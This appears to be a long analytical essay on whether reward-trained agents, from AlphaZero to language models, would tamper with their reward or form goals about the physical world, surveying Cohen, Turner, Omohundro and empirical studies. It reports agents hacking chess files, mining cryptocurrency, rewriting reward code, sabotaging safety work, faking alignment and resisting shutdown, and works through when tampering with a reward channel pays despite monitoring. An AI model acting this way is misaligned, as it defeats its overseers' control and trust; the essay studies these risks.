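Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, tested this by putting models in losing positions against the chess engine Stockfish. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek R1 interfered with the game's files in a substantial fraction of trials, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after a hint that normal play would not work.

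The result shows that a model can use the computer around a game without any training on that particular set-up. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary play. Honest play has almost no chance of success from a losing position against a far stronger opponent, so anything else that might count as a win becomes more attractive. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* makes the related criticism that the chess design forces a conflict between honesty and achieving the goal. The hint also had an effect, so a rate of interference describes a model together with its prompt. A follow-up could separate these influences by varying the starting position, the opponent's strength and the wording of the instructions one at a time. All of these models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the original rates would be a poor estimate for current agents.

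A more serious case outside games followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Some reports of agents reaching the hardware do not establish any link to the score. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a language-model agent that a team connected with the Chinese company Alibaba trained to carry out software tasks. The team reports that the agent used some of the graphics processors provided for training to mine cryptocurrency, which involves running calculations that can earn digital money. Mining was not part of the tasks or needed to complete them.

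The evidence that the agent's actions had effects outside its training environment is fairly strong. When Alibaba Cloud's firewall first flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, the team suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. After the alerts recurred, the team compared their times with the agent's training records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the model's logs showed it starting the actions responsible. The firewall and training records are separate evidence of the agent's role, but both come from the developers' own account.

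*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that mining helped the agent achieve something, but the paper reports no benefit to the task and no higher reward in the episodes where mining occurred. If anything, mining took computing power away from training. The agent might have been repeating a pattern from its earlier training data, or trying out actions that its reward neither encouraged nor discouraged.

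The account also omits the number of episodes involved and any comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning, both of which would help explain where the behaviour came from. If mining was already as common before that stage, reinforcement learning probably did not cause it. If mining became more common during training, the team could compare rewards on the same task with and without mining, then rerun the training with mining unable to affect the result. If mining still increased, something other than a reward for mining would have to explain it.

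## What a learner can conclude about where its reward comes from

An agent that writes kernels gets its speed reward based on what a timer records. A distal model of reward ties the reward to the event the designers care about, the kernel's real speed, while a proximal model ties it to the signal a device physically records, the timer's reading. Both models predict the same rewards as long as the timer works. Their predictions differ only when something changes the reading without changing the speed.

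A similar pair of explanations fits the Go program's rewards. In the distal model, +1 comes when the program wins, and in the proximal model, it comes when a certain memory cell holds a 1. More games of the same kind can't help a learner choose between them, because under Bayes' rule an observation that two hypotheses predict equally well leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. A learner that initially assigns the distal model 99 times the probability of the proximal one will still do so after 21 million ordinary games.

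### The box and the camera

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that this ambiguity would lead a sufficiently advanced agent to interfere with whatever process supplies its reward. Cohen explains the argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The agent starts with no model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number. Because the box is accurate by assumption, a badly chosen measure can't be the cause of any problems that follow.

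The distal model here is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model is that it equals the number the camera sees. Both predict the agent's next reward, so an experiment can separate them. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a paper marked 1 in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the signal comes from the camera.

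Cohen's argument rests on six assumptions:

1. **Hypotheses about reward.** The agent is at least as good as a human at working out where its reward might come from. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do very well, it has to guess early on what earns points in each new game, and then check.
2. **Rational planning.** The agent plans sensibly under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
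3. **No strong bias towards the distal model.** The agent does not start out considering the distal model vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. **Cheap experiments.** Testing the two models costs little compared with what the agent could gain.
5. **Available power.** Some sequence of actions would let the agent take control of its reward and keep it.
6. **Winning.** A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker ones in a contest that it is possible to win.

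From the first four assumptions, Cohen infers that the agent will run an experiment like the one with the paper, reject the distal model and start maximising the number that reaches the camera. The last two explain why he expects a catastrophe rather than just a useless machine. People would object to the paper and switch the agent off, so its best plan is to prevent them from doing so.

The agent would keep protecting its reward even when that reward was already fairly safe. Over a billion steps at 1 per step, raising the probability of keeping the maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ adds 900 units of expected reward. Cohen therefore expects the agent to go on using energy and materials for protection, including resources that people need to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, he and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced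 reinforcement learning agent.

Cohen doubts that the argument applies to an agent too weak to take over, since people would switch it off if it did anything that looked bad. This makes the argument difficult to test. If today's agents leave their reward channels alone, the argument might be wrong, or the agents might still be too weak to gain from interfering.

### When a test is worth its cost

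Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step by doing its job, and could earn 1 per step by covering the camera if the proximal model is true. It gives that model a probability of 0.01. Preparing the paper takes two steps without reward, so a test costs 1 unit. With H steps remaining afterwards, the expected net gain from testing is

0.01 × 0.5 × H − 1

which is positive only if H is greater than 200. In general, a test that costs c pays when H exceeds c/(pg), where p is the probability of the proximal model and g is the gain per step if it is true. With discounting, the effective horizon takes the place of H, so γ has to be above about 0.995.

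Covering the camera permanently without testing would be a bad bet. If the distal model is true and the agent neglects its job, it might earn nothing, so the expected change in reward is 0.01 × 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.5, a loss of 0.49 per step. Testing first makes a hypothesis with a 1% probability worth acting on, because the agent can go back to work if the hypothesis is false.

For a universal learner such as AIXI, p depends on how long each hypothesis is when written as a program, because every extra bit halves its initial weight. With the same cost and gain as before, every extra bit in the proximal model therefore roughly doubles the horizon at which testing pays:

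| Extra length of the proximal model | Its probability | Testing pays beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 7 bits | 0.8% | about 260 steps |
| 20 bits | one in a million | about 2 million steps |
| 50 bits | one in 10¹⁵ | about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps |

This suggests a possible defence. One of the podcast's hosts asked Cohen whether trainers could cover the camera themselves a few times and tell the agent that those rewards were not real. Cohen answered that the trainers would need a signal to tell it so, such as a button, and that a slightly longer proximal model would then fit, in which reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. He thought it worth investigating whether many such complications could make the proximal model so long that the agent ignored it. By the arithmetic above, 10 extra bits would multiply the required horizon by about 1,000.

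The risk of getting caught matters in a different way, because the loss from being switched off grows with the horizon. Suppose the operators notice a test with probability q and then shut the agent down permanently. At q = 0.005, the agent needs a horizon of about 400 steps, instead of 200, for testing to be worthwhile. At q = 0.01, testing is not worthwhile at any horizon, because the agent is as likely to lose 0.5 per step as to gain it. Reliable monitoring could therefore deter even a very far-sighted agent, if the agent expects it to work. Cohen's fourth assumption is that a very intelligent agent would usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward.

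A short horizon also undermines that assumption, since an experiment then takes up more of the time that counts. (BoMAI, a design by Cohen and two colleagues, relies partly on this.)

### The Go program and the universal learner

Most of the assumptions fail for a Go program that has the rules in its code. Cohen prefers to describe AlphaZero's task as optimal control (finding the best actions in a known environment), although he adds that the fit is imperfect because the opponent is unknown. The table compares the Go program with AIXI in two situations.

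| Assumption | Go program with the rules | AIXI, seeing only Go | AIXI, operating a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hypotheses about reward | Fails: the code supplies the scoring rule | Holds | Holds |
| 2. Rational planning | Fails: the search treats the rules as certain | Holds | Holds |
| 3. No strong bias | Fails | Probably fails | Plausible |
| 4. Cheap experiments | Fails: it can only choose moves | Probably fails | Depends on the horizon |
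| 5. Available power | No known route | Depends on what moves can affect | Depends on what the computer can reach |
| 6. Winning | Only at Go | Plausible | Plausible |

AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions by definition, but it doesn't automatically satisfy the third. In Cohen's view, "I get reward for winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on Earth, and a computer there rewards me when it judges that I have won", so a rational agent that sees only chess would spend no time on the second. He also doubts that an agent could test the second hypothesis by moving chess pieces.

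An agent that operates a computer already has to model files, programs and devices, so the hypothesis that its reward comes from a particular file adds only a few bits to its model. AIXI cannot represent a machine that computes its own choices, but it can represent a camera, a wire or a file, which is all the argument requires. The same learner could therefore ignore its reward channel while playing Go and investigate it while doing office work.

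### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau had already asked in 2011 what different kinds of agent would do if they could alter their own inputs. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. Every action has two parts, an ordinary action and a short program that the box runs on the next observation before the agent receives it. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. They consider four universal learners with different objectives:

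- **The reinforcement learning agent** maximises reward, which arrives as part of its observation. It programs the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum.
- **The goal-seeking agent** gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and prefers to get there sooner. It programs the box to display those observations.
- **The prediction-seeking agent** gets a utility of 1 for each correct prediction of its next input. It programs the box to produce something easy to predict.
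- **The knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It doesn't keep using the box, because observations that it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world beyond.

The reinforcement learning agent uses the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner, where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. At r̄ = 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds, far above the 1% in the camera example. Ring and Orseau compare using the box with not using it, and they assume the worst case for the box: if it does not exist, trying to use it earns nothing and leaving it alone earns the maximum. An agent that could test for the box while giving up little reward would need much less confidence to try it.

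The goal-seeking agent can have a far lower threshold, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If actually reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes four, the agent uses the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 1 in 64.

The reinforcement learning agent needs to change only its reward, so it can still see the world while it uses the box, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see. Deluding itself therefore doesn't make the reinforcement learning agent harmless, since it can still notice threats to its reward and plan against them.

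These results are informal arguments, as Ring and Orseau acknowledge, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to learn about the delusion box. They also depend on defining utility in terms of what the agent receives. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard instead proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the environment. An agent that wants the number on the magic box to be high would gain nothing from covering the camera, because its model would still contain the box with 0.4 on it. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate one would have much simpler problems, just as he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

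### Turner's objection

Cohen and colleagues, like Ring and Orseau, analyse agents that choose actions to maximise reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training with reward does not generally produce such agents. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

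Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has strengthened computations about rubbish, not buttons. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it could change the robot so that it no longer tidies up.

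Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people do not treat this as their main aim.

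Theorems also show that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that these theorems depend on the agent trying everything, which no sensible agent in the real world would do. With REINFORCE, for example, if a policy covers its camera with a probability of one in a billion per step, a million steps of training will almost certainly contain no instance of this for the algorithm to reinforce. If the agent did press the button by accident early on, training would make it more likely to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what the button does.

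Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real training produces anything like AIXI. In 2023, he added a note to his essay saying that it concerns model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without learning to predict the consequences of actions.

### Agents that plan, and the dispute about AlphaZero

The restriction to model-free methods matters because an agent with a learned model of reward can evaluate actions it has never tried. If the model has learned that reward depends on what the camera sees, it will predict a high reward for covering the camera, and a planner that maximises predicted reward will cover it at the first good opportunity. If the model has learned that reward depends on the number on the box, the planner will leave the camera alone unless it calculates that a test is worthwhile. Whether a planner interferes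 therefore depends partly on how its model generalises, which is the subject of Cohen's third assumption.

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen says he thinks "the agent believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "the agent just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. He prefers the first description because it shows how strong a bias the agent needs in order to ignore the alternative explanation of its reward. He also thinks evolution is a poor guide to how training will shape agents, because evolution could act only on situations that had occurred. Sperm banks are too recent to have influenced human motives much, but a training algorithm with a model of the world could invent such cases and train the agent on them.

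This reply is convincing for an agent that has to work out its task as it goes along, but less so for one that does the same job every day, because, as Cohen accepts, a narrow task may not require reasoning about what earns reward.

Critics of Turner's essay often cite AlphaZero as a planner that does aim at reward. Turner argues that because AlphaZero's search relies on its network's estimates, the search and network together might instead pursue something that correlated with winning in training, such as capturing stones. He agrees that a system would be optimising reward if most of its strength came from searching directly for rewarded outcomes.

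One commenter replied that the network is only a shortcut, because with enough search the program would examine every continuation to the end of the game, and errors in the network's estimates would stop mattering. Go and chess programs that use this kind of search also give up territory or pieces when ahead if that makes a win more certain, which suggests that they are not simply collecting stones or pieces.

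Both arguments are sound, but which one applies depends on whether the search can reach the end of the game. Even with only two sensible moves per turn, a position with 100 moves left has about 10³⁰ continuations, too many to search, so in the middle of a game the program depends heavily on its network. Near the end, the search can reach final positions and apply the real scoring rule. If the operators lowered White's compensation for moving second without retraining the network, the program should therefore adapt in the last few moves, but its opening play should still reflect the old rule.

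Neither side's argument implies that AlphaZero would interfere with its reward. Even an unlimited search would maximise the result on a simulated board, which does not include the memory cell where the result is recorded. Cohen and colleagues' argument is more relevant to a planner that learns to predict reward from experience and acts in a world that contains the device recording the reward.

### What language models have shown so far

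Turner originally thought that an agent would learn to care about its task before it knew anything about reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. He has since withdrawn this argument for language models, which have already learned about reward from pretraining text when reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doubts that ordinary training will produce it spontaneously.

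Recent models do find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted, as some of the kernel-writing agents in *SOL-ExecBench* did. But this does not show that they valued the score itself. An agent could submit such code because it had misunderstood the task, or because training had strengthened a habit that happened to produce false timings. Turner distinguishes these unintended solutions from attempts to change the reward mechanism, and only such attempts would be strong evidence against his view.

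Direct tests of tampering are rarer. In 2024, Anthropic trained Claude models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. The models rewrote that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This supports Turner's prediction for those models, but they are more than two years old. Even a small rate could still matter for an agent that gets millions of opportunities to tamper.

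The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is closer to what Cohen and colleagues describe, because learning what a scorer records is a step towards telling a proximal model from a distal one. But a person taking an exam with unclear marking criteria might also want to know how it will be marked, so the agents' apparent interest in the scorer is not enough to show what they would have done with the information.

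A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. A model that writes "this will get a higher reward" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how people write about AI. Or it may want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Turner's definition suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could give a model tasks with a faulty checker and tell it truthfully that the checker will reject the correct solution and accept a particular wrong one. They would also need to tell it that the user wants the correct solution, since a helpful model might otherwise try to satisfy the checker. If the model usually submits the wrong solution across many kinds of task, it is putting the recorded score ahead of the task. Running the same test on the model before reinforcement learning would show whether that training created the preference or the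 model already had it.

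## Whether an agent trained on a game can have goals about the physical world

An agent can't plan to protect a processor that it can't represent. The goals a game-playing agent could have therefore depend on what it can represent, which depends on its training data and on where its planning method gets the game's rules.

### What three kinds of player can represent

Every branch of AlphaZero's search is a sequence of Go positions, and extra computation only adds more Go positions. If a program searched all 362 moves the network can output at every turn, a billion times as much computing power would let it look only about three and a half moves further ahead. A full-sized board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and none of them represents anything outside the game, such as a power cable.

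The network that guides the search can learn concepts that nobody programmed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) cites research that found human chess concepts, such as king safety, in AlphaZero's network. But these concepts all summarise positions, because the network trains only on positions. Even if a recurring hardware fault left a pattern in the recorded games, the search would still simulate games without faults, because it uses the fixed rules that the designers gave it.

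MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans with a model that it learns from experience. The model has three parts:

1. One function turns recent observations, such as a board position or frames from a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
2. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward.
3. A third estimates, from a hidden state, which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

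MuZero's search runs entirely on hidden states, which don't have to contain enough detail to reproduce the board or screen. In Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength. MuZero uses the real rules to exclude illegal moves only at the current board position. Deeper in the search, illegal moves can be included, and the network has to learn from experience that they never occur.

MuZero's model can include anything that affects its observations or rewards. Suppose some moves heated the server, and the game froze and counted as a loss whenever the server overheated. Part of the hidden state could come to track the temperature, because that would help predict losses, and MuZero could then plan to avoid overheating. This would be a goal about hardware only in a weak sense, since a hot server and an odd rule of the game would produce the same data. In an ordinary run of Go, the hardware has no such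 effect on observations or rewards for MuZero to learn from.

A language model differs from both because it trains on a vast amount of text before its developers train it on a game. The text describes processors, data centres and people who switch machines off. When Ngo and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 questions about AI architecture and training, it answered 85% correctly. The model had the facts, although using them in a plan is harder than answering questions about them.

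What a network learns about depends more on its training data than on the type of network. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, but it had no data from which to learn about anything else.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero | Language model trained further on a game |
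|---|---|---|---|
| Rules used in planning | Written by the designers | Learned from play | Learned from text and play |
| Training data | Positions and results | Observations, actions and rewards | Text about much of the world, plus the game |
| Can it represent its processor? | No | Only as a pattern in its data | Yes |
| What extra computation adds | More Go positions | More steps in the learned model | More reasoning about anything it knows |

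*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, generalizes from AlphaZero to argue that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. No amount of computing power, it concludes, could lead the program to pursue that goal outside chess. This is right about AlphaZero's search but much less reassuring about a language model, whose reasoning nobody has restricted to chess. The post accepts that a program whose search space includes actions in the world could find harmful strategies, and gives the example of a military drone taught to play chess. It dismisses this case as begging the question, but an agent that plays through a computer is a real case of the same kind.

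### The chess robot that resists being switched off

The post was a reply to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that a chess-playing robot will be dangerous unless its designers take special precautions, because it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. His later *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the case for self-protection to a single inference: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none while you are off, you should try to stay on.

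Whether a chess-playing robot has a reason to prevent its own shutdown depends on how many games its goal covers. "Play good chess" could mean winning the current game or winning as many as possible of the 1,000 games after it. Suppose the robot wins 90% of its games, and its owner has a 10% chance of switching it off for good after the current one. Preventing the switch-off does nothing to help it win the current game, but adds an expected 0.1 × 900, or 90, wins over the next 1,000.

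The robot also has to know about the switch and be able to act on it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, assumes both conditions. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal, and he assumes that it can model the effects of its actions to some extent. Given those assumptions and a goal that covers future games, the conclusion is hard to avoid. The argument doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which can't act in the physical world or model the effects of doing so.

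Omohundro thought that narrow systems would come to have goals about the physical world by improving themselves. He expected almost every sufficiently powerful system, whatever its design, to converge on the same kind of behaviour and to treat any barrier as a problem to solve. But a system has to represent a barrier before it can treat it as a problem. Training improves AlphaZero's play by making it better at judging positions, without AlphaZero choosing to improve.

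### Müller and Cannon's question, and Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask how a chess program could ever step outside its "frame", the set of things it treats as relevant to the problem. They point out that AlphaZero is already far better than any human at its games yet knows nothing about the rest of the world or even its own workings.

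Müller and Cannon use this question to attack a standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They think the first premise requires general intelligence, which can move between frames, and the second requires instrumental intelligence, which finds good means to a fixed goal. They compare a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is, with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order.

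Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go program. Supporters of the argument that AI poses an existential risk assume that such a program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but that it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because a program that can think beyond the game to consider banks should also be able to reconsider its goal.

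Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a thought can be "accessible" in two ways. An agent may be able to consider a statement, or it may be able to conclude that the statement is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing people is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing people is bad may be false for that agent, and intelligence helps an agent reject false claims.

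The agent could also consider changing its goal, but it would judge the change by its current goal. Häggström describes an exceptional case in which an AI whose goal is to have more paperclips does change its goal. A stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the AI agrees. The AI agrees because this results in more paperclips.

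Häggström concedes that Müller and Cannon could be right if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold.

 

His reply leaves the original question open because it assumes a Go player that is already superintelligent and knows about banks and power switches. It doesn't explain how a program like AlphaZero could become such a player. Thinking harder about Go wouldn't be enough, and someone would have to give the program data about the wider world and a planning method that can use them.

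### Whether chess programs have goals at all

An online essay, *Chess bots do not have goals*, objects to saying that a chess program is "trying to win". After training, the program receives no reward for winning. It doesn't seek out more games, set traps for weak opponents or react when an opponent makes an illegal move. The essay also claims that a chess program can't tell that successive boards come from the same game. This is not quite true of AlphaZero, whose input includes the seven preceding positions.

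The essay's main argument is that many different goals look the same on the board. Let W be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if the server stays on. An agent could be maximising

U = W + kS

for any number k. If no move affects S, every value of k ranks the moves in the same order, so training on games can't favour one value over another. For a network that starts with no knowledge of servers, k is effectively zero, because representing S would use up capacity without improving play. A language model can represent S before it plays its first game. Whatever concern for servers it has picked up elsewhere, training on games of this kind gives it no direct reason to lose.

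A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, replied that chess programs are safe because they have few possible outputs, not because they lack goals. Developers can list every move in advance and check that none is dangerous, but they can't do this for a general system.

The essay's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters more. On this view, training a language model to play chess well would not make it want to win outside chess. The author used "goal" to mean a simple description that predicts an agent's behaviour. "Trying to win" predicts a chess program's moves very well but not what it does in the wider world, where it ignores many actions that would help it win.

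Much of this dispute is about what "goal" means. Ngo and colleagues offer a more useful definition, under which a policy plans towards a goal if it represents outcomes it could influence, predicts which actions lead to which outcomes, and consistently picks actions it predicts will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. AlphaZero's search and network together plausibly meet this definition. The outcomes they represent are all results of games, so AlphaZero can have a goal without having one about the physical world.

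Limiting the number of outputs is a separate protection, and it can fail on its own. The five-in-a-row program crashed its opponents with a legal move. A player that understood language could also use moves to send a message. Each choice among 362 outputs carries about 8.5 bits, so 100 moves could carry about 850 bits, enough for a sentence of roughly 100 characters. Sending it would probably lose the game, but a short list of possible moves is less reassuring when the player knows about people who might read them.

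### An abstract end with physical means

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as survival and acquiring resources. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines a machine that turns the Solar System into computing hardware because its only final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

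Nothing the machine does can change whether the hypothesis is true. What it can bring about is that some computer produces a proof or a counterexample, which is a physical event. To pursue that event as Bostrom describes, the machine would need several things that AlphaZero lacks:

- **A model of computers.** It has to predict that more hardware would make an answer more likely. AlphaZero has no variable for hardware.
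- **Actions that obtain computers.** It might run commands, spend money or persuade people. AlphaZero can only choose moves.
- **A goal that counts the answer however it arrives.** If the machine's goal were to find a proof by using the hardware it already has, buying more would not count as success. AlphaZero's search recognises only wins that legal moves produce.
- **Enough time.** The goal has to extend past the period in which the machine is building computers instead of doing mathematics.

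An ordinary theorem prover can have the same abstract goal without any of these. It searches through sequences of logical steps, so its plans include axioms and lemmas but not physical things such as factories.

A modest final goal does not necessarily limit the means. Bostrom notes that a machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count. Suppose a machine has a proof that it considers 99.9% certain, and each further check halves the remaining doubt. The gains in certainty are 0.0005, 0.00025, 0.000125 and so on, always above zero. If checking has no downside and the machine has nothing more valuable to do, it never stops. If each check has a downside equal to losing 0.0001 of certainty, it stops after three.

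Bostrom accepts that an agent may have little reason to pursue resources if it lacks technology that makes them easy to obtain and use, and that competition from equally powerful agents could also affect whether pursuing them is worthwhile. The machine in the Solar System example is assumed to face neither obstacle.

### How a goal could become wider than its training

Ngo and colleagues suggest that a capable agent's goals will be expressed in the concepts it has learned, so the goals will apply wherever the concepts do. Suppose a robot learns in a simulated kitchen to keep plates from breaking. If a real plate activates the same internal features as a simulated one, the robot's goal covers real plates too, even though training never rewarded it for protecting one.

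AlphaZero's goal can affect physical stones if an operator enters the position from a wooden board and plays the moves the program picks. But the program still receives only grids of zeros and ones, so its goal has not expanded to include the board or the stones.

A language model has many more ways to generalise. It might understand "win" as playing better than the opponent, making the opponent resign, or getting the server to record a victory. All three interpretations are consistent with an ordinary game. The last one makes files and processes relevant to the goal, and the model already has concepts for those.

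Ngo and colleagues give two main reasons to expect broad goals. Developers may train models directly on ambitious tasks, such as running an organisation. Broad goals may also be simpler to represent, since "follow instructions" has fewer conditions than "follow instructions in English". InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained mostly on English instructions, also followed instructions in French. This is fair evidence that a learned tendency can cross languages, but weak evidence that a goal learned over minutes would extend to years, or that a goal learned in a game would extend to the machine running it. Concepts can also have built-in limits. For example, most people who want to win a friendly game of Go don't regard drugging their opponent as a way of winning it.

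### Two sources of goals that outlast the episode

A goal can also expand to cover a longer period. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model might come to care about consequences after the incentivized episode, which is the period whose consequences can affect its training.

One way a goal can extend beyond an episode is that nothing in training gave it a time limit. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins might learn to pursue coins in general, because during training this works as well as pursuing coins only in the current episode. A model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem might still have the goal of solving it after the five minutes are up. Models may also measure time in steps or tokens instead of hours, which makes their goals less likely to end exactly when an episode does.

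Training penalises a goal about the physical world whenever pursuing it lowers the agent's reward, which is the main reason to doubt that an agent trained on a game could have one. If an agent has five minutes to solve a problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century, it earns nothing. Developers can exploit this by offering the agent one coin now or ten after the episode, then training it not to wait. Carlsmith warns that this works best before the agent understands its own training. An agent that does understand it, and wants the most coins in the long run, might take the one coin to avoid being changed.

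In the other case, training creates the long-term goal because the goal leads the model to act in ways that earn more reward. Suppose a model is curious about science, but its curiosity sometimes distracts it from the task. If it cared about satisfying that curiosity over many years, it might decide to perform well in training so that it could pursue science later. This would raise its reward, so training would reinforce the longer-term goal.

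Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights in small steps, so each step would have to increase reward. Making the curiosity last slightly longer might not do so. Carlsmith thinks a tiny change to the brain of someone who mainly wants to spend time with his family could not make him care most about the distant future. He doesn't rule the route out, though, because intuitions about what small changes can achieve are unreliable. For example, people once found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve.

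Neither route seems possible for the Go network. In the first, a goal of winning every future game would require the network to represent future games, but its input covers only the current one. The second requires a model that understands its own training.

### What happened when researchers trained models narrowly

The standard early evidence that agents can learn the wrong goal comes from games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level while still avoiding obstacles competently. Agents did this much less often when the coin had been placed elsewhere in a few per cent of the training levels.

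Ngo and colleagues describe another environment from these experiments, in which agents earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. Boxes outnumbered keys in training. When the researchers reversed this, the agents kept collecting keys, even when they had more than they could use. They behaved as if keys were valuable in themselves, although keys had been only a means to reward. Ngo and colleagues worry that training on real tasks could reinforce acquiring money or computing power in the same way. In the experiments, however, the mistaken goals were still about coins, walls and keys, the only kinds of things the agents had encountered.

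Language models can generalise much further. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected more than 1,000 examples of an assistant exploiting flawed grading methods on short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They trained GPT-4.1 and several other models to imitate the examples. The models then exploited graders in new settings. GPT-4.1 also behaved in ways unrelated to grading. It wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, gave users dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down.

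The last result resembles Omohundro's prediction but doesn't confirm his explanation. The models learned by imitation, without earning any reward, and nothing suggests that GPT-4.1 worked out that it needed to stay on to exploit more graders. It might instead have learned to act like the sort of AI that cheats, and its pretraining text contains many stories in which such an AI also resists shutdown.

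Anthropic used real reinforcement learning in a study published in November 2025. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be vulnerable. One cheat was to end the program early with a code that made the tests appear to have passed. At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse on tests of other kinds of misconduct. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be better behaved than it was.

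The researchers then changed the training prompt to present the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The actions and rewards were nearly the same, so reward alone can't explain what spread to other tasks. How the model interpreted the cheating apparently mattered too. AlphaZero could not respond to such a change, because its input cannot include a description of what a move means.

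Both studies show that training on a narrow set of tasks can change how a model treats files, users and its own shutdown, as long as it already has information about them. Neither shows that a model acquired a lasting final goal. Both were designed to produce or encourage cheating, so the rates they report are weak evidence about ordinary training, and the models are about a year older than those of late 2026.

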